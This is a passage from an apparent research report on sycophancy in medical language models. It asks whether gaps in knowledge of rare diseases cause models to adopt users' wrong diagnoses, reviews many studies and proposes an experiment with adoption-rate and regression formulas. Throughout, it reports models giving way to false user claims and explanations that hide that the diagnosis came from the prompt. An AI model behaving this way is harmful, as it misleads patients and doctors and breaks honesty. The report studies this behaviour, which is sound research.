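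On the 1,153 questions the researchers checked, 73% to 93% of visible answers, depending on the model, didn't mention the user's assertion. Most of those answers had adopted it. A doctor reading only the explanation usually couldn't tell that the model had taken the diagnosis from the prompt. The same problem arises with content steering.

### Claimed expertise and the timing of a challenge

The consumer-health experiment by Ping and colleagues is closer to a conversation because the user states the role directly. The five models answered 500 questions in 48 combinations of role, evidence, timing and access to a verified answer, in 1.2 million trials. The user's claim was always false. When users challenged a correct answer, claiming to be a physician instead of a layperson multiplied the odds that the model would give way by 2.62. Claiming to be a medical student multiplied them by 2.19,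 and claiming to be a nurse by 1.23.

A larger effect for physicians is reasonable, and MUSE also found more switching when the prompt cited an attending physician. The ranking of students above nurses is harder to justify on grounds of reliability. It may reflect how the models associate each role with medical knowledge, or the wording of the prompts. The absolute differences were small, with models giving way in 9.0% of challenges from physicians and 5.1% of those from laypeople.

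The effect of fabricated evidence depended on when the user made the false claim. If the claim was in the user's first message, citing several fabricated sources raised the rate at which models endorsed it from 2.0% to 3.1%. If the user made the claim after the model had answered correctly, the same kind of evidence lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%. In the two models whose reasoning Ping and colleagues analysed, more of the reasoning went to checking the user's claim and sources when the claim followed a correct answer.

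The overall rates were 2.5% for a claim in the first message and 7.0% for a later challenge. Ping and colleagues calculated the first rate from all questions, but the second only from questions the model had initially answered correctly. The difference is consistent with pressure having more influence once a conversation is under way, but it doesn't measure that influence exactly.

In half of the trials, the prompt included the verified answer before the conversation began. Models still gave way to 6.3% of later challenges, compared with 7.8% without the answer. The raw difference probably understates how much the answer helped, because having it allowed models to get harder questions right at first, and those questions then counted in the results. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues found that the odds of giving way were 2.3 times as high without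 the verified answer.

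## Whether the knowledge gap causes the adoption

Models tend to adopt a user's diagnosis more often when they were unsure beforehand, but that doesn't prove that a knowledge gap was the cause. The causal argument has four steps: models have learned rare diseases poorly, poor learning leaves them measurably uncertain, uncertainty gives the user's suggestion more influence, and that added influence changes the leading diagnosis. The evidence is weaker for the later steps, and the third is probably wrong as stated.

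### From rarity to uncertainty

Researchers have directly tested whether models learn rare diseases poorly, and Jiang and colleagues found much lower accuracy on ultra-rare ones. The link between rarity and poor learning is weaker for diseases that are rare among patients but common in textbooks, such as cystic fibrosis.

The pattern also exists outside medicine, though not in every model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how much models could recall about 600 subjects, split into three popularity groups by how many statements each had in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% for the least popular group to 39% for the most popular. Between 75% and 79% of the model's statements were correct in every group, so it said less about obscure subjects without being wrong much more often. Llama 4 Scout recalled less than 9% in all three groups, and rarity won't predict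 the gaps of a model that knows little about any subject.

Models aren't reliably uncertain about what they have learned poorly. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models made more errors on less popular subjects, but their confidence didn't fall in proportion. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern for ultra-rare diseases, and models can also give the same wrong answer every time.

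*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which may help explain when this happens, separates errors of association, which draw on things a model associates with the subject, from baseless errors, which do not. Errors of association are harder to detect from the model's internal activity because that activity resembles correct recall. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were baseless errors and 1% were errors of association. For the most viewed subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%.

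That may not help detect gaps about rare diseases, because a diagnostic question lists findings without naming the disease, and the model may associate many of those findings with common conditions. A model that diagnoses osteoarthritis in a patient with alkaptonuria is using a real association between stiff joints and osteoarthritis. A gap about a rare disease may therefore cause less visible doubt than a gap about an obscure person.

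### From uncertainty to adoption

A switch rate depends on both how firmly a model held its answer and how far the suggestion moved it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the two separately. They compared the probabilities models gave to multiple-choice options with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B." The lead is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one, in log odds. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The suggested answer can become the model's top choice only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

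The researchers tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sorted the questions each version had answered correctly into fifths by the size of its lead. The lead was several times larger in the most certain fifth than in the least certain, while the push varied by at most a factor of two or three. Switching fell steeply as the lead grew.

So uncertainty reduces the weight a suggestion needs to be adopted, but doesn't seem to add much to the weight it has. The Fabry example assumed the same, with a twelvefold push in both versions of the model. Kawada and Kellis's evidence-integration law even predicts that a suggestion moves a confident model further than an unsure one. With a prior weight of 0.4, the user in the four-disease example multiplies the odds of B by about 25 in the confident model and by about 6 in the unsure one, because the confident model has a larger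 preference to discount.

If switching depends on how far the model's own diagnosis leads the user's, entropy is an imperfect substitute for that lead. Suppose a model is evenly split between sarcoidosis and tuberculosis and gives lymphoma a probability of 0.1%. Its entropy is about one bit, but sarcoidosis leads lymphoma by 500 to 1, so the model should rarely switch to lymphoma when a user suggests it. This may be one reason entropy only modestly predicted switching on the diagnosis questions in MUSE, where the suggestion was usually a random wrong option.

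Several studies outside medicine support the link between weak prior knowledge and adoption. Wu and colleagues found it in all six question sets in ClashEval. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports average sycophancy rates of 24% for questions about people and 25% for arts and entertainment, compared with about 15% for geography and for science and technology. The difference remained among questions of equal difficulty. The paper's proposed explanation is that models hold facts about particular people and works less firmly. The same might be true of facts about particular rare diseases.

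In some conversations, models adopt the user's answer even when they have no apparent knowledge gap. When the user wrote "I think the answer is X" after the model had answered, the post-trained models that Yao and colleagues tested switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came before the question, they switched on 12% to 52%. Every post-trained version of OLMo-2 switched on all of the answers it was most certain of. Only Qwen2.5 Instruct switched much less often as its certainty grew, and it switched on about a quarter of its most certain answers. If a model always switches, filling its knowledge gaps won't stop it from adopting a user's diagnosis. These were small models answering with a single letter, however, and larger ones may behave differently.

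In the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, when a user's suggestion led a model to drop its first answer, the model often moved to a third diagnosis instead of adopting the user's.

### The missing study

As of December 2026, no published study appears to combine disease prevalence, prior uncertainty and a user's suggestion, though three studies each cover part of this combination.

| Study | Rarity | Uncertainty beforehand | Suggestion |
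|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Cases grouped by prevalence | Stated confidence and token probabilities | None |
| Guo and colleagues (MUSE) | Cases not grouped by rarity | Answer entropy | A new wrong option |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Only the patient's claim to have a rare disease | Stated confidence and token probabilities | Correct, wrong and invented diagnoses |

Guo and colleagues hypothesize that a knowledge gap can lead a model to adopt the user's diagnosis. Their introduction gives the example of a model that is given a rare case outside its training text and adopts the user's diagnosis because it is uncertain. But their experiment uses exam questions and doesn't check which diseases the models had learned.

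A study that combined all three would still leave some doubt about whether the knowledge gap causes the adoption, because rare diseases differ from common ones in ways besides the model's knowledge of them. For example, cases of rare diseases may be more ambiguous.

### Other reasons for switching to rise with entropy

At least four other explanations could produce the pattern in MUSE, and each has a control that could test it.

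| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would favour the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The case is ambiguous | Clinicians rate its ambiguity without seeing the model's answers | Among cases with the same rating, entropy no longer predicts switching |
| The model's answers are unsteady | Ask again after a neutral remark | The answer changes about as often as after a suggestion |
| The model would have chosen the new option from the start | Show all the options at once in a separate conversation | The model picks the option about as often as it later switches to it |
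| A request to reconsider implies an error | Disagree without naming a diagnosis | The model drops its answer about as often as when the user names one |

Clinicians who rate how ambiguous each case is need to be specialists in the disease. A generalist may rate a case of alkaptonuria as ambiguous because of the same lack of knowledge that makes the model's diagnosis uncertain. Specialists would recognise the dark urine and rate the case as clear. If researchers used generalists' ratings to account for ambiguity, they could remove the effect of the knowledge gap they were trying to measure.

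Random variation in a model's answers can look like deference to the user. A model that answers sarcoidosis 60% of the time and tuberculosis 40% will give different answers 48% of the time when asked the same question twice, even if no user suggests a diagnosis. MUSE does not repeat the question neutrally, so it cannot measure this variation.

The right baseline for the new option is a choice between two answers. Suppose the model, given all ten options, answers sarcoidosis 45% of the time and lymphoma 15%. Lymphoma then makes up a quarter of the answers that name either one. If the model switches from sarcoidosis to lymphoma 40% of the time after a suggestion, that is 15 percentage points above the baseline.

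Manoranjan and colleagues found that vague doubt alone can change a model's answer, especially an uncertain one. Researchers therefore need to run a control that expresses only vague doubt at every level of uncertainty. Subtracting one average from all the switch rates would leave part of doubt's effect in the slope of switch rate against uncertainty.

Mentioning an answer can also make a model more likely to give it, even if nobody endorses it. Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is X" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that X was the answer. An experiment on deference should therefore include a condition that mentions the diagnosis without endorsing it. Otherwise, the results may reflect the effect of naming the disease rather than deference to the user.

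### Switching at zero entropy and alignment training

Guo and colleagues attribute switching at zero entropy to alignment training, meaning instruction tuning and training on human ratings. But they tested only models with this training, and they leave a comparison with base models, which are trained only to predict text, for future work.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, made a comparison of this kind by testing 741 checkpoints, or saved copies, from 30 training histories that ran from early text prediction to the released model. Each test used a short account of a person's action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other, so that every checkpoint started from the same answers. The user then stated the opposite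 opinion, challenged the answer without giving an opinion, or made a neutral remark.

The neutral remark was needed as a control because, at the end of OLMo-3 7B's first training stage, the model abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time even when the user only said they had been looking at the question again. Huang and Cai subtracted the rate of such changes from the rate after the user stated an opinion.

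In most of the training histories, models already adopted the user's diagnosis before alignment training. The excess for OLMo-3 7B rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers added text that included instructions and answers. K2-Horizon 3.7B adopted the user's diagnosis from its earliest public checkpoint. Apertus 8B mostly did not until its developers trained it on example conversations, which raised the excess from 10 points to 27. The excess typically changed by 11 points between the base model and the released one, rising in some models and falling in others.

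These results are evidence against the idea that training on human preferences creates the behaviour. They don't rule out instruction-following as a cause, because OLMo-3's behaviour changed when its training began to include instruction data. Huang and Cai note that other things changed at the same time, so they can tell when the behaviour appeared but not which change produced it.

Yao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about challenges that name no alternative. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained version abandoned its correct answers more often than its base model did, at every level of certainty. The two studies' results may differ because models abandon a planted verdict more easily than an answer they chose. Huang and Cai challenged verdicts that they had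 planted, some of which the models would never have given, whereas Yao and colleagues challenged answers that the models had chosen and got right.

#### Which questions a model gives way on

Alignment training had a clearer effect on which questions made a model give in to the user. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for each released model, after accounting for how it answered without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, using the checkpoint from its own preference training as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for a different model trained from the same base. In the peanut case, the user's opinion raised the chance that Hermes-3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own model, built on the same base, the chance rose from 49% to 60%.

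Two models built from the same base model were initially trained on the same text, so they should share many knowledge gaps. If they give in to the user on different questions, those gaps can't fully explain why. The results were similar for 240 factual claims, but none of the tests involved diagnosis.

Still, within a typical model, behaviour without pressure accounted for 71% of the variation between moral questions in how much the user's opinion mattered, and 45% of the variation between factual claims. Knowledge gaps could therefore contribute, since they are one reason a model's answers can be unsteady.

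#### How training can hide a gap

Alignment training also makes answers look more certain. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, it multiplied the typical lead over the second-choice answer, measured in log odds, by between two and twenty, without a matching gain in accuracy. Suppose a base model prefers osteoarthritis to alkaptonuria by 3 to 1. If training multiplies the log odds by five, the odds become 3^5 to 1, or 243 to 1, and the model has about a two in three chance of giving the same answer in all of 100 tries. If it does, MUSE would put the model in the zero-entropy group, although training added no knowledge of either disease.

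De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that this extra certainty helps protect models against users' suggestions. On the same factual questions, switching fell from 23.3% in base versions to 16.3% in instruction-tuned ones. The tuned versions had much larger leads, but suggestions shifted those leads about as far as in the base versions, relative to the spread of each version's own leads. In six of the 23 pairs, however, the tuned version was more vulnerable to its most damaging prompt, and five of those six pairs were models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

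De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident could make it easier to sway. A model that expressed appropriate doubt about a rare disease such as alkaptonuria might therefore adopt more of users' wrong diagnoses than an overconfident one.

Switching at zero entropy therefore has mixed causes. Some of it probably comes from alignment training, particularly when a user objects without naming an alternative. Some may predate that training, and some may come from knowledge gaps that training has hidden.

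### Filling the gap for some diseases and not others

The decisive experiment would change what a model knows and nothing else. A researcher could start with 200 rare diseases that the model fails to diagnose and can't describe when asked about them by name, then give it the missing knowledge about 100 of them, chosen at random. The researcher would then test the model on new cases of all 200 diseases, with and without a user's wrong suggestion.

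Because the gaps to fill were chosen at random, the two groups of diseases should be alike in ambiguity, fame and anything else that affects switching. Suppose adoption falls from 45% to 25% for the diseases the model has learned about and from 45% to 41% for the others. Something other than the new knowledge caused the 4-point fall, so the knowledge caused the remaining 16 points of the 20-point fall.

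The model may lack knowledge of the patient's disease, the suggested disease or both, so a fuller version would fill each gap separately.

#### Supplying reference text

The easier way to fill a knowledge gap is to add a description of the disease to the prompt. But this also makes the prompt longer, moves the user's remark relative to the question, and may imply that the answer is in the text. If the model then adopts the user's diagnosis less often, any of these changes could be the reason. The control is a prompt with an irrelevant text of the same length and style, such as a description of a disease that the patient clearly doesn't have.

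Even with that control, the clinical description might reduce adoption only because it names Fabry disease, since mentioning a disease can raise its probability as an answer. A third text could name Fabry disease equally often but cover only the history of its discovery. If that text reduced adoption as much as the clinical description did, the reduction would be due to the name rather than the clinical information.

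Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, ran the closest existing experiment, on 709 general research questions. They first recorded a wrong answer that each model gave without help, then put that answer back into the conversation. In one version, a user stated the answer with certainty and asked the model to confirm it. The model received either no passages, passages on the topic without the answer, passages with partial evidence, or passages that contained the answer. The researchers kept the three kinds of passage within about 10% of each other in length.

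Gemma declined to answer more than half the time when given passages without the answer, compared with 8.5% when given no text. Comparing full evidence with no text would therefore have mixed the effect of receiving passages with the effect of the information in them.

The table shows results with the insistent user. The first column of figures compares passages that contain the answer with passages that don't. The second shows how much the user's insistence lowered accuracy when the passages contained the answer.

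| Model | Accuracy gained from the answer | Accuracy lost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 90.2 points | 3.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.3 points | 12.6 points |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 40.4 points | 32.9 points |

Supplying the information nearly eliminated the user's influence on Gemma and Qwen. The user's claim still made gpt-oss somewhat less accurate, but the model adopted the wrong answer in only 4.7% of replies and more often declined to answer. Nemotron adopted the user's answer 49.1% of the time. It did so on 43.3% of the questions it had answered correctly from the same passages when no user made a claim, so a lack of information can't explain those adoptions.

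This is good evidence that missing information can cause adoption, and that the share of adoption it explains varies greatly between models. The effect would probably be smaller in diagnosis. The passages in this experiment contained the answer, whereas a description of Fabry disease doesn't establish that a particular patient has it. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that a bare assertion can also outweigh a medical argument.

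#### Setting the prior directly

Another approach is to change the model's starting belief without changing its knowledge. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), the prompt gave an earlier risk estimate of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% for the same patient with the same findings, and the researchers measured how far the model's next estimate moved.

Adding a user's suggestion to this design would show whether a weaker starting belief leads to more adoption, but not that ignorance weakened the belief. Like the user's suggestion, the risk estimate is a claim in the prompt, so a model that defers to it may simply defer to whatever the prompt says.

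### Adding rare-disease knowledge by training

Training can fill a gap without adding text to the prompt. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) controlled how well a 1-billion-parameter model learned chosen facts. During training, software tested the model on each fact and adjusted how often the fact appeared to keep the result near a target. The same method, applied to facts about diseases, could produce a model that knew some diseases well, others slightly and others not at all. Researchers could use that model to test whether entropy rises and then falls as knowledge grows, as it does in the invented alkaptonuria table.

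Two existing systems show how much rare-disease knowledge developers can add. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built RareSeek-R1 by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 149,000 texts about rare diseases, a third of them hospital records. They gave several other models the same training. Average accuracy rose by 11.8% on records from the hospitals that had supplied training data, by 9.6% on records from other hospitals, and by 4.4% on cases that mostly listed key findings. Further training on worked examples of diagnostic reasoning added 9.5%, 7.9% and 3.9%, respectively.

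The smaller gains on less familiar material suggest that part of the improvement came from learning how certain hospitals write. The developers also caution that accuracy may decline for ultra-rare diseases, which had little training data.

RareSeek-R1 can also search a database that links genes, findings and diseases. On 147 patients, searching it raised the model's first-choice accuracy only from 31.2% to 33.2% when the model had just the hospital record, but from 57.5% to 77.0% when it also had the patient's suspicious gene variants. Reference material seems to help most when the case contains something specific to look up. An experimenter who supplies reference text therefore needs to check that it improved diagnosis before interpreting any change in how often the model adopts the user's diagnosis.

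The lookup helped more with Phenopacket Store cases that listed only findings, raising accuracy from 21.0% to 41.4%. Some of that gain may be circular, as with Jiang and colleagues' retriever, because the database may draw on the same papers that described the patients.

In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025) describe RareScale. They used a rule-based medical program to simulate patients with 575 rare diseases and trained a small model on the resulting conversations. That model reads a new conversation and passes up to five possible rare diseases to GPT-4o, which makes the final list. The share of lists that included the right disease rose from 56.8% to 74.4%, but the share that put it first rose only from 28.7% to 33.1%.

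RareScale can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of deference, because it supplies the added knowledge as a list of suggestions. The small model's list contained the right disease 88.8% of the time, so GPT-4o could have improved by copying from it. When GPT-4o generated the rare candidates itself, accuracy fell to 52.7%. So the quality of the list mattered, but a better list would also help a model that accepted every suggestion.

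#### Deference before and after

Neither team appears to have tested how often its model adopted a user's wrong diagnosis before and after adding the knowledge, and no other study of rare diseases seems to have done so. Such a test would also have to include correct suggestions, because training might make a model less likely to accept any suggestion, right or wrong. Better knowledge should make it reject more wrong diagnoses while still accepting right ones. When Shapira and colleagues tried to make models less sycophantic, the drop in deference to users was closely correlated with the drop in following good sources (0.87 for leading commercial models and 0.90 for open-weight ones).

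The comparison closest to a causal test is between Gemma-3-27B and its medically trained version, MedGemma-27B. When patients pressed a plausible wrong diagnosis, Gemma's accuracy fell by 31.9 percentage points and MedGemma's by 17.1. But nobody randomly chose which diseases MedGemma would learn about. MedGemma was also less swayed when patients expressed vague doubt or suggested invented diseases, which no medical text could have covered. It may have been more confident in the correct diagnosis, or its training may have made it less responsive to patients in general.

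## Estimating frequency and strength on rare cases

A researcher with access to a model, several hundred patient cases and some help from specialists could estimate both of the quantities described in the Fabry example. The first is how many times in every hundred cases a knowledge gap causes the model to adopt the user's diagnosis, and the second is how far a user's suggestion moves the model's probabilities. The hard parts are finding cases the model hasn't already read and covering enough different diseases.

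### Choosing the cases

The study compares cases of rare diseases with cases of common ones. Orphanet gives the prevalence of many rare diseases, and a count of papers in PubMed gives a rough idea of how much text about each one could have been in a model's training data. The researcher should record both, because how rare a disease is can differ from how little has been written about it.

Each rare case needs a matching common case from the same specialty, similar in length and rated about as ambiguous by specialists. The man with Fabry disease has burning pain in his hands and feet and protein in his urine. His match could be a man with type 2 diabetes who has burning feet, protein in his urine and high blood sugar. Both might see a kidney specialist, and each description could be about 150 words long.

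The suggested diagnoses also need to match across groups. If users proposed mostly common diseases in one group and rare ones in the other, the groups would differ in two ways. Amyloidosis can damage both nerves and kidneys, so it is a plausible wrong suggestion for either man.

| What the user suggests | Fabry case | Diabetes case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None |
| The right diagnosis | Fabry disease | Diabetes |
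| A plausible wrong diagnosis | Amyloidosis | Amyloidosis |
| An implausible wrong diagnosis | Asthma | Asthma |

Amyloidosis is itself rare, so a second version of the test could suggest vitamin B12 deficiency, which is common and could explain the burning pain in both men. Comparing the two versions would show whether the model's knowledge of the suggested disease matters in addition to its knowledge of the patient's disease.

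### Cases the model has already read

Most detailed public descriptions of patients with rare diseases come from case reports, which are also in the models' training text. A model that has memorised a report may name the right disease every time and reject any other diagnosis a user suggests, yet fail with a new patient who has the same disease. A study that used such reports would underestimate the effect of knowledge gaps.

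The best way to avoid testing on memorised cases is to use cases that appeared after the developer finished collecting the training text. Unpublished hospital records also work, if the hospital agrees and the researcher removes identifying details. If only older reports are available, the researcher can change the patient's age and occupation, reorder the findings and reword the text, while a specialist checks that the decisive findings are still there. Running both versions gives a rough test of memorisation, because a model that has memorised the report should do better on the original. Rewriting won't help if the findings are so unusual in combination that the model can recognise the case from them alone.

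Common cases have the same problem, since exam questions circulate online with their answers. A study that paired newly published rare cases with old exam questions would overstate how well the model knows the common diseases.

Published reports also tend to be more complete than a first consultation. The doctors who write them already know the diagnosis, so they include the findings that turned out to matter. Jiang and colleagues tested how much this helps by deleting the most informative 30% of each patient's findings. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro then diagnosed 5.6% of ultra-rare cases correctly, down from 18.6%. The test was deliberately harsh, but it suggests that models would be less accurate in real consultations than on published reports. Limiting each case to what the doctor knew at the first visit would be more realistic.

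### Running the test

The researcher first measures the model's uncertainty. They give the model each case 100 times without suggesting a diagnosis, always in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off. In separate conversations, they ask what the model knows about the patient's disease and the diseases suggested as diagnoses.

The first 50 answers to each case give its entropy. The other 50 show how often the model names each suggested diagnosis unprompted, which is the baseline for excess adoption. Using the same answers for both would create a false link between entropy and excess adoption. If amyloidosis happened to come up a few extra times, the case would have higher entropy and a higher baseline, and therefore lower excess adoption.

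Comparing the two halves is also what *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test. Both samples come from the same model under the same conditions, so the true difference between them is zero. If amyloidosis is clearly more common in one half than in the other across many cases, the software or the scoring has a fault.

The researcher then runs each case ten times with each of the three suggestions, changing only the name of the disease in a fixed sentence such as "I think this is amyloidosis." The researcher runs the control conditions from the previous section, such as vague doubt and a mention without endorsement, in the same way.

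Ten answers per case are enough here because more repetition would add little precision. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that an average score is uncertain partly because of which questions the researcher happened to choose and partly because the model's answers to each question vary. Repetition reduces only the second source of uncertainty. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average by a third. By Miller's formula, ten answers reduce it by 60%, and no number of answers could reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires new cases. Estimating entropy takes more answers per case because the researcher has to catch diagnoses that the model seldom gives.

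Lowering the temperature would make the answers steadier, but Miller advises against using it for that purpose. Suppose a model's chances of correctly answering a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 100%, which triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature would also hide the uncertainty the study is meant to measure.

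With 300 rare and 300 common cases and 130 conversations per case, the main test takes 78,000 conversations, not counting the controls and the questions about the diseases.

### How often models adopt the suggestion

The simplest measure of frequency is the adoption rate:

adoption rate = conversations in which the model ranks the suggested diagnosis first ÷ all conversations with that suggestion

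Excess adoption subtracts what the model would have done anyway:

excess adoption = adoption rate − rate at which the model ranks the same diagnosis first with no suggestion

In the Fabry example, the model put amyloidosis first 60% of the time with the suggestion and 10% without it, so excess adoption was 50 percentage points. Correct suggestions can't raise the rate as much, because a model that already diagnoses Fabry disease 96% of the time can improve by at most four percentage points when the user suggests it.

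If the user suggests a diagnosis only after the model has answered, the model will already have given that diagnosis in some conversations. Manoranjan and colleagues didn't count those as adoptions. Excluding them doesn't remove the cases where the model would have switched to the suggested diagnosis by chance, so the researcher still needs comparison conversations in which the user makes a neutral remark instead.

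The attributable share is the fraction of adoptions that would not have happened had the model been certain:

attributable share = (adoption rate in all cases − adoption rate in certain cases) ÷ adoption rate in all cases

Epidemiologists use the same formula, with smoking in place of uncertainty, to estimate what fraction of lung cancers is due to smoking. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* also uses this example. If a population had 50 lung cancers per 100,000 people each year, and its non-smokers had 10 per 100,000, smoking would account for 80% of the cases.

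#### The attributable share in MUSE

Guo and colleagues didn't calculate attributable shares. The last column of this table gives shares calculated for this report from their switch rates on the MedXpertQA diagnosis questions, using zero entropy as a proxy for certainty.

| Model | Switch rate, all questions | Switch rate, zero entropy | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models | 31.3% | 29.0% | 7% |
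| GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 16.6% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1% | 24.9% | 8% |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 43.2% | 37.1% | 14% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13.1% | 10.4% | 21% |

For the average model, the calculation is (31.3 − 29.0) ÷ 31.3, or about 7%. On these figures, the other 93% or so of switches would have happened even if the models had been certain of every answer.

A large effect of uncertainty doesn't guarantee a large share. Uncertainty raised Llama's switch rate by 23 percentage points, but the rates imply that Llama was uncertain on only about 9% of the questions. Olmo's rate rose by four points, but it was uncertain on about 60% of them. The share also depends on the subject. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 32% on business questions and 3% on diagnosis. The diagnosis figure is rough because Guo and colleagues gave the model only 300 questions. By chance alone, the true share could be anywhere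 from zero to about 20%.

The calculation assumes that if the models had been certain about every question, they would have switched on the ones that made them uncertain as rarely as they did on the others. *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors* explains that attributable fractions in general are causal and need a causal definition. It describes the same person with and without the exposure in "two almost identical universes". MUSE instead compares different questions, and those that leave a model uncertain may also differ from the others in other ways.

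The 7% share is a rough estimate. If some zero-entropy answers hide knowledge gaps, the switch rate for "certain" questions is too high, which makes the share too low. The share is too high if models would have changed some uncertain answers anyway. If some of the uncertainty comes from ambiguous questions, knowledge gaps explain only part of the share. The estimate also comes from difficult exam questions, which Guo and colleagues did not select for rarity.

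#### Why rare cases could have a larger share

Knowledge gaps could account for a larger share of the wrong diagnoses a model adopts in rare diseases than in common ones, even if the model is no more deferential about rare diseases at a given level of certainty. Suppose a model adopts wrong suggestions in 15% of cases where it is certain and 30% where it is uncertain, whether the disease is rare or common. Suppose also that it is uncertain in 20% of common cases and 60% of rare ones.

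| | Common cases | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Adoptions per 100 cases | 18 | 24 |
| Adoptions if the model were always certain | 15 | 15 |
| Adoptions due to uncertainty | 3 | 9 |
| Attributable share | 17% | 37.5% |

In a hundred rare cases, the model is certain in 40 and adopts the suggestion in six of them. It is uncertain in the other 60 and adopts the suggestion in 18, for a total of 24 adoptions. Uncertainty causes nine of these, three times as many as in common cases. The overall rate rises only from 18% in common cases to 24% in rare ones, so a study that reported just those two rates would make the effect look small.

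If the developer removed all of the model's uncertainty, the adoption rate in the rare cases would fall from 24% to 15%, so most of the adoptions would still happen. Reducing the rate further would require changing how the model responds to users.

These figures are simple adoption rates. Suppose the model would have chosen the suggested diagnosis without the suggestion in 5% of the uncertain cases and none of the certain ones. Subtracting these rates would leave excess adoption of 25 points in uncertain cases and 15 in certain ones. The average across the rare cases would then be 21 points, and the attributable share would fall to 29%. A careful study should therefore calculate the share from excess adoption.

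### How strongly a suggestion moves the model

The strength of a suggestion is the change in the log odds of the suggested diagnosis:

strength = log(odds with the suggestion) − log(odds without it)

If the probability of amyloidosis rises from 5% to 40%, its odds rise from 1:19 to 2:3, a factor of about 12.7, whose natural logarithm is about 2.5. Odds are a better measure than percentage points because multiplying the odds by the same factor changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts.

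The researcher can compare this factor directly with the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule requires, which was 4.5 for the user in the four-disease example.

The calculation fails if the model never names the suggested diagnosis unprompted, because the odds of that diagnosis without the suggestion are then zero. A common remedy is to add half an answer to each count, but the result depends heavily on the number of answers. If the diagnosis never appears without the suggestion and appears 40% of the time with it, this method gives a factor of about 28 with 20 answers in each condition and about 135 with 100. If the developer provides token probabilities and the model answers without reasoning, the researcher can read small probabilities directly.

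The slope of adoption against entropy also measures strength, by showing how much more often the model adopts a suggestion as its uncertainty grows. If the adoption rate is 15% at zero bits and 30% at one bit, each bit multiplies the odds of adoption by about 2.4. At the same slope, the rate at two bits would be about 51%. The slope can be steep even if the user's remark has the same influence at every level of uncertainty, because the model's own diagnosis has a smaller lead when the model is uncertain, and a smaller lead is easier to overturn.

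Comparing how often a model adopts right and wrong suggestions shows whether it is using its knowledge to judge them. A model that adopts 70% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones is mostly just agreeing. One that adopts 45% and 10% accepts fewer right suggestions but is much better at telling them from wrong ones. For a fair comparison, both rates must come from the same cases, and these should be ones the model usually got wrong without help, since a right suggestion can't correct an answer that is already right.

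### Combining the cases in a regression

Logistic regression can use the results of all the cases at once. It estimates how each factor changes the log odds of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether the model adopted the suggestion:

log odds of adoption = a + b × entropy + c × rare + case effect + disease effect

Here "rare" is 1 for a rare disease and 0 for a common one. The number a is the log odds of adoption in a typical common case with zero entropy, b is the change in log odds per bit of entropy, and c is the difference in log odds between rare and common cases with the same entropy. The case effect accounts for differences in adoption between cases with the same entropy. The disease effect, shared by all cases of one disease, accounts for such differences between diseases. A regression with these terms is called a mixed-effects model. *Sample size determination across study designs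 in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a standard analysis for grouped data. The researcher would fit one regression for each kind of suggestion.

The value of c shows whether uncertainty accounts for the difference between rare and common diseases. In the invented example, the odds of adoption are 44% higher in rare cases. That difference disappears once the regression controls for whether the model was certain, because in both groups the model adopts 15% of suggestions when certain and 30% when uncertain. If c stayed well above zero in a real study, something else about rare cases would be raising adoption, possibly a knowledge gap that entropy didn't detect.

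The regression should also separate zero-entropy cases where the model was right from those where it gave the same wrong answer every time. If the model adopts the user's diagnosis much more often in the second group, knowledge gaps that entropy doesn't detect are probably contributing.

#### Errors in measured entropy

If the model answers each case only a few times, some uncertain cases will look certain by chance, which can greatly reduce the estimated attributable share. Suppose a researcher wrongly classed a third of the uncertain rare cases in the invented example as certain. The "certain" group would then contain 40 cases with an adoption rate of 15% and 20 with a rate of 30%, for an average of 20%. This error alone would lower the estimated attributable share from 37.5% to about 17%.

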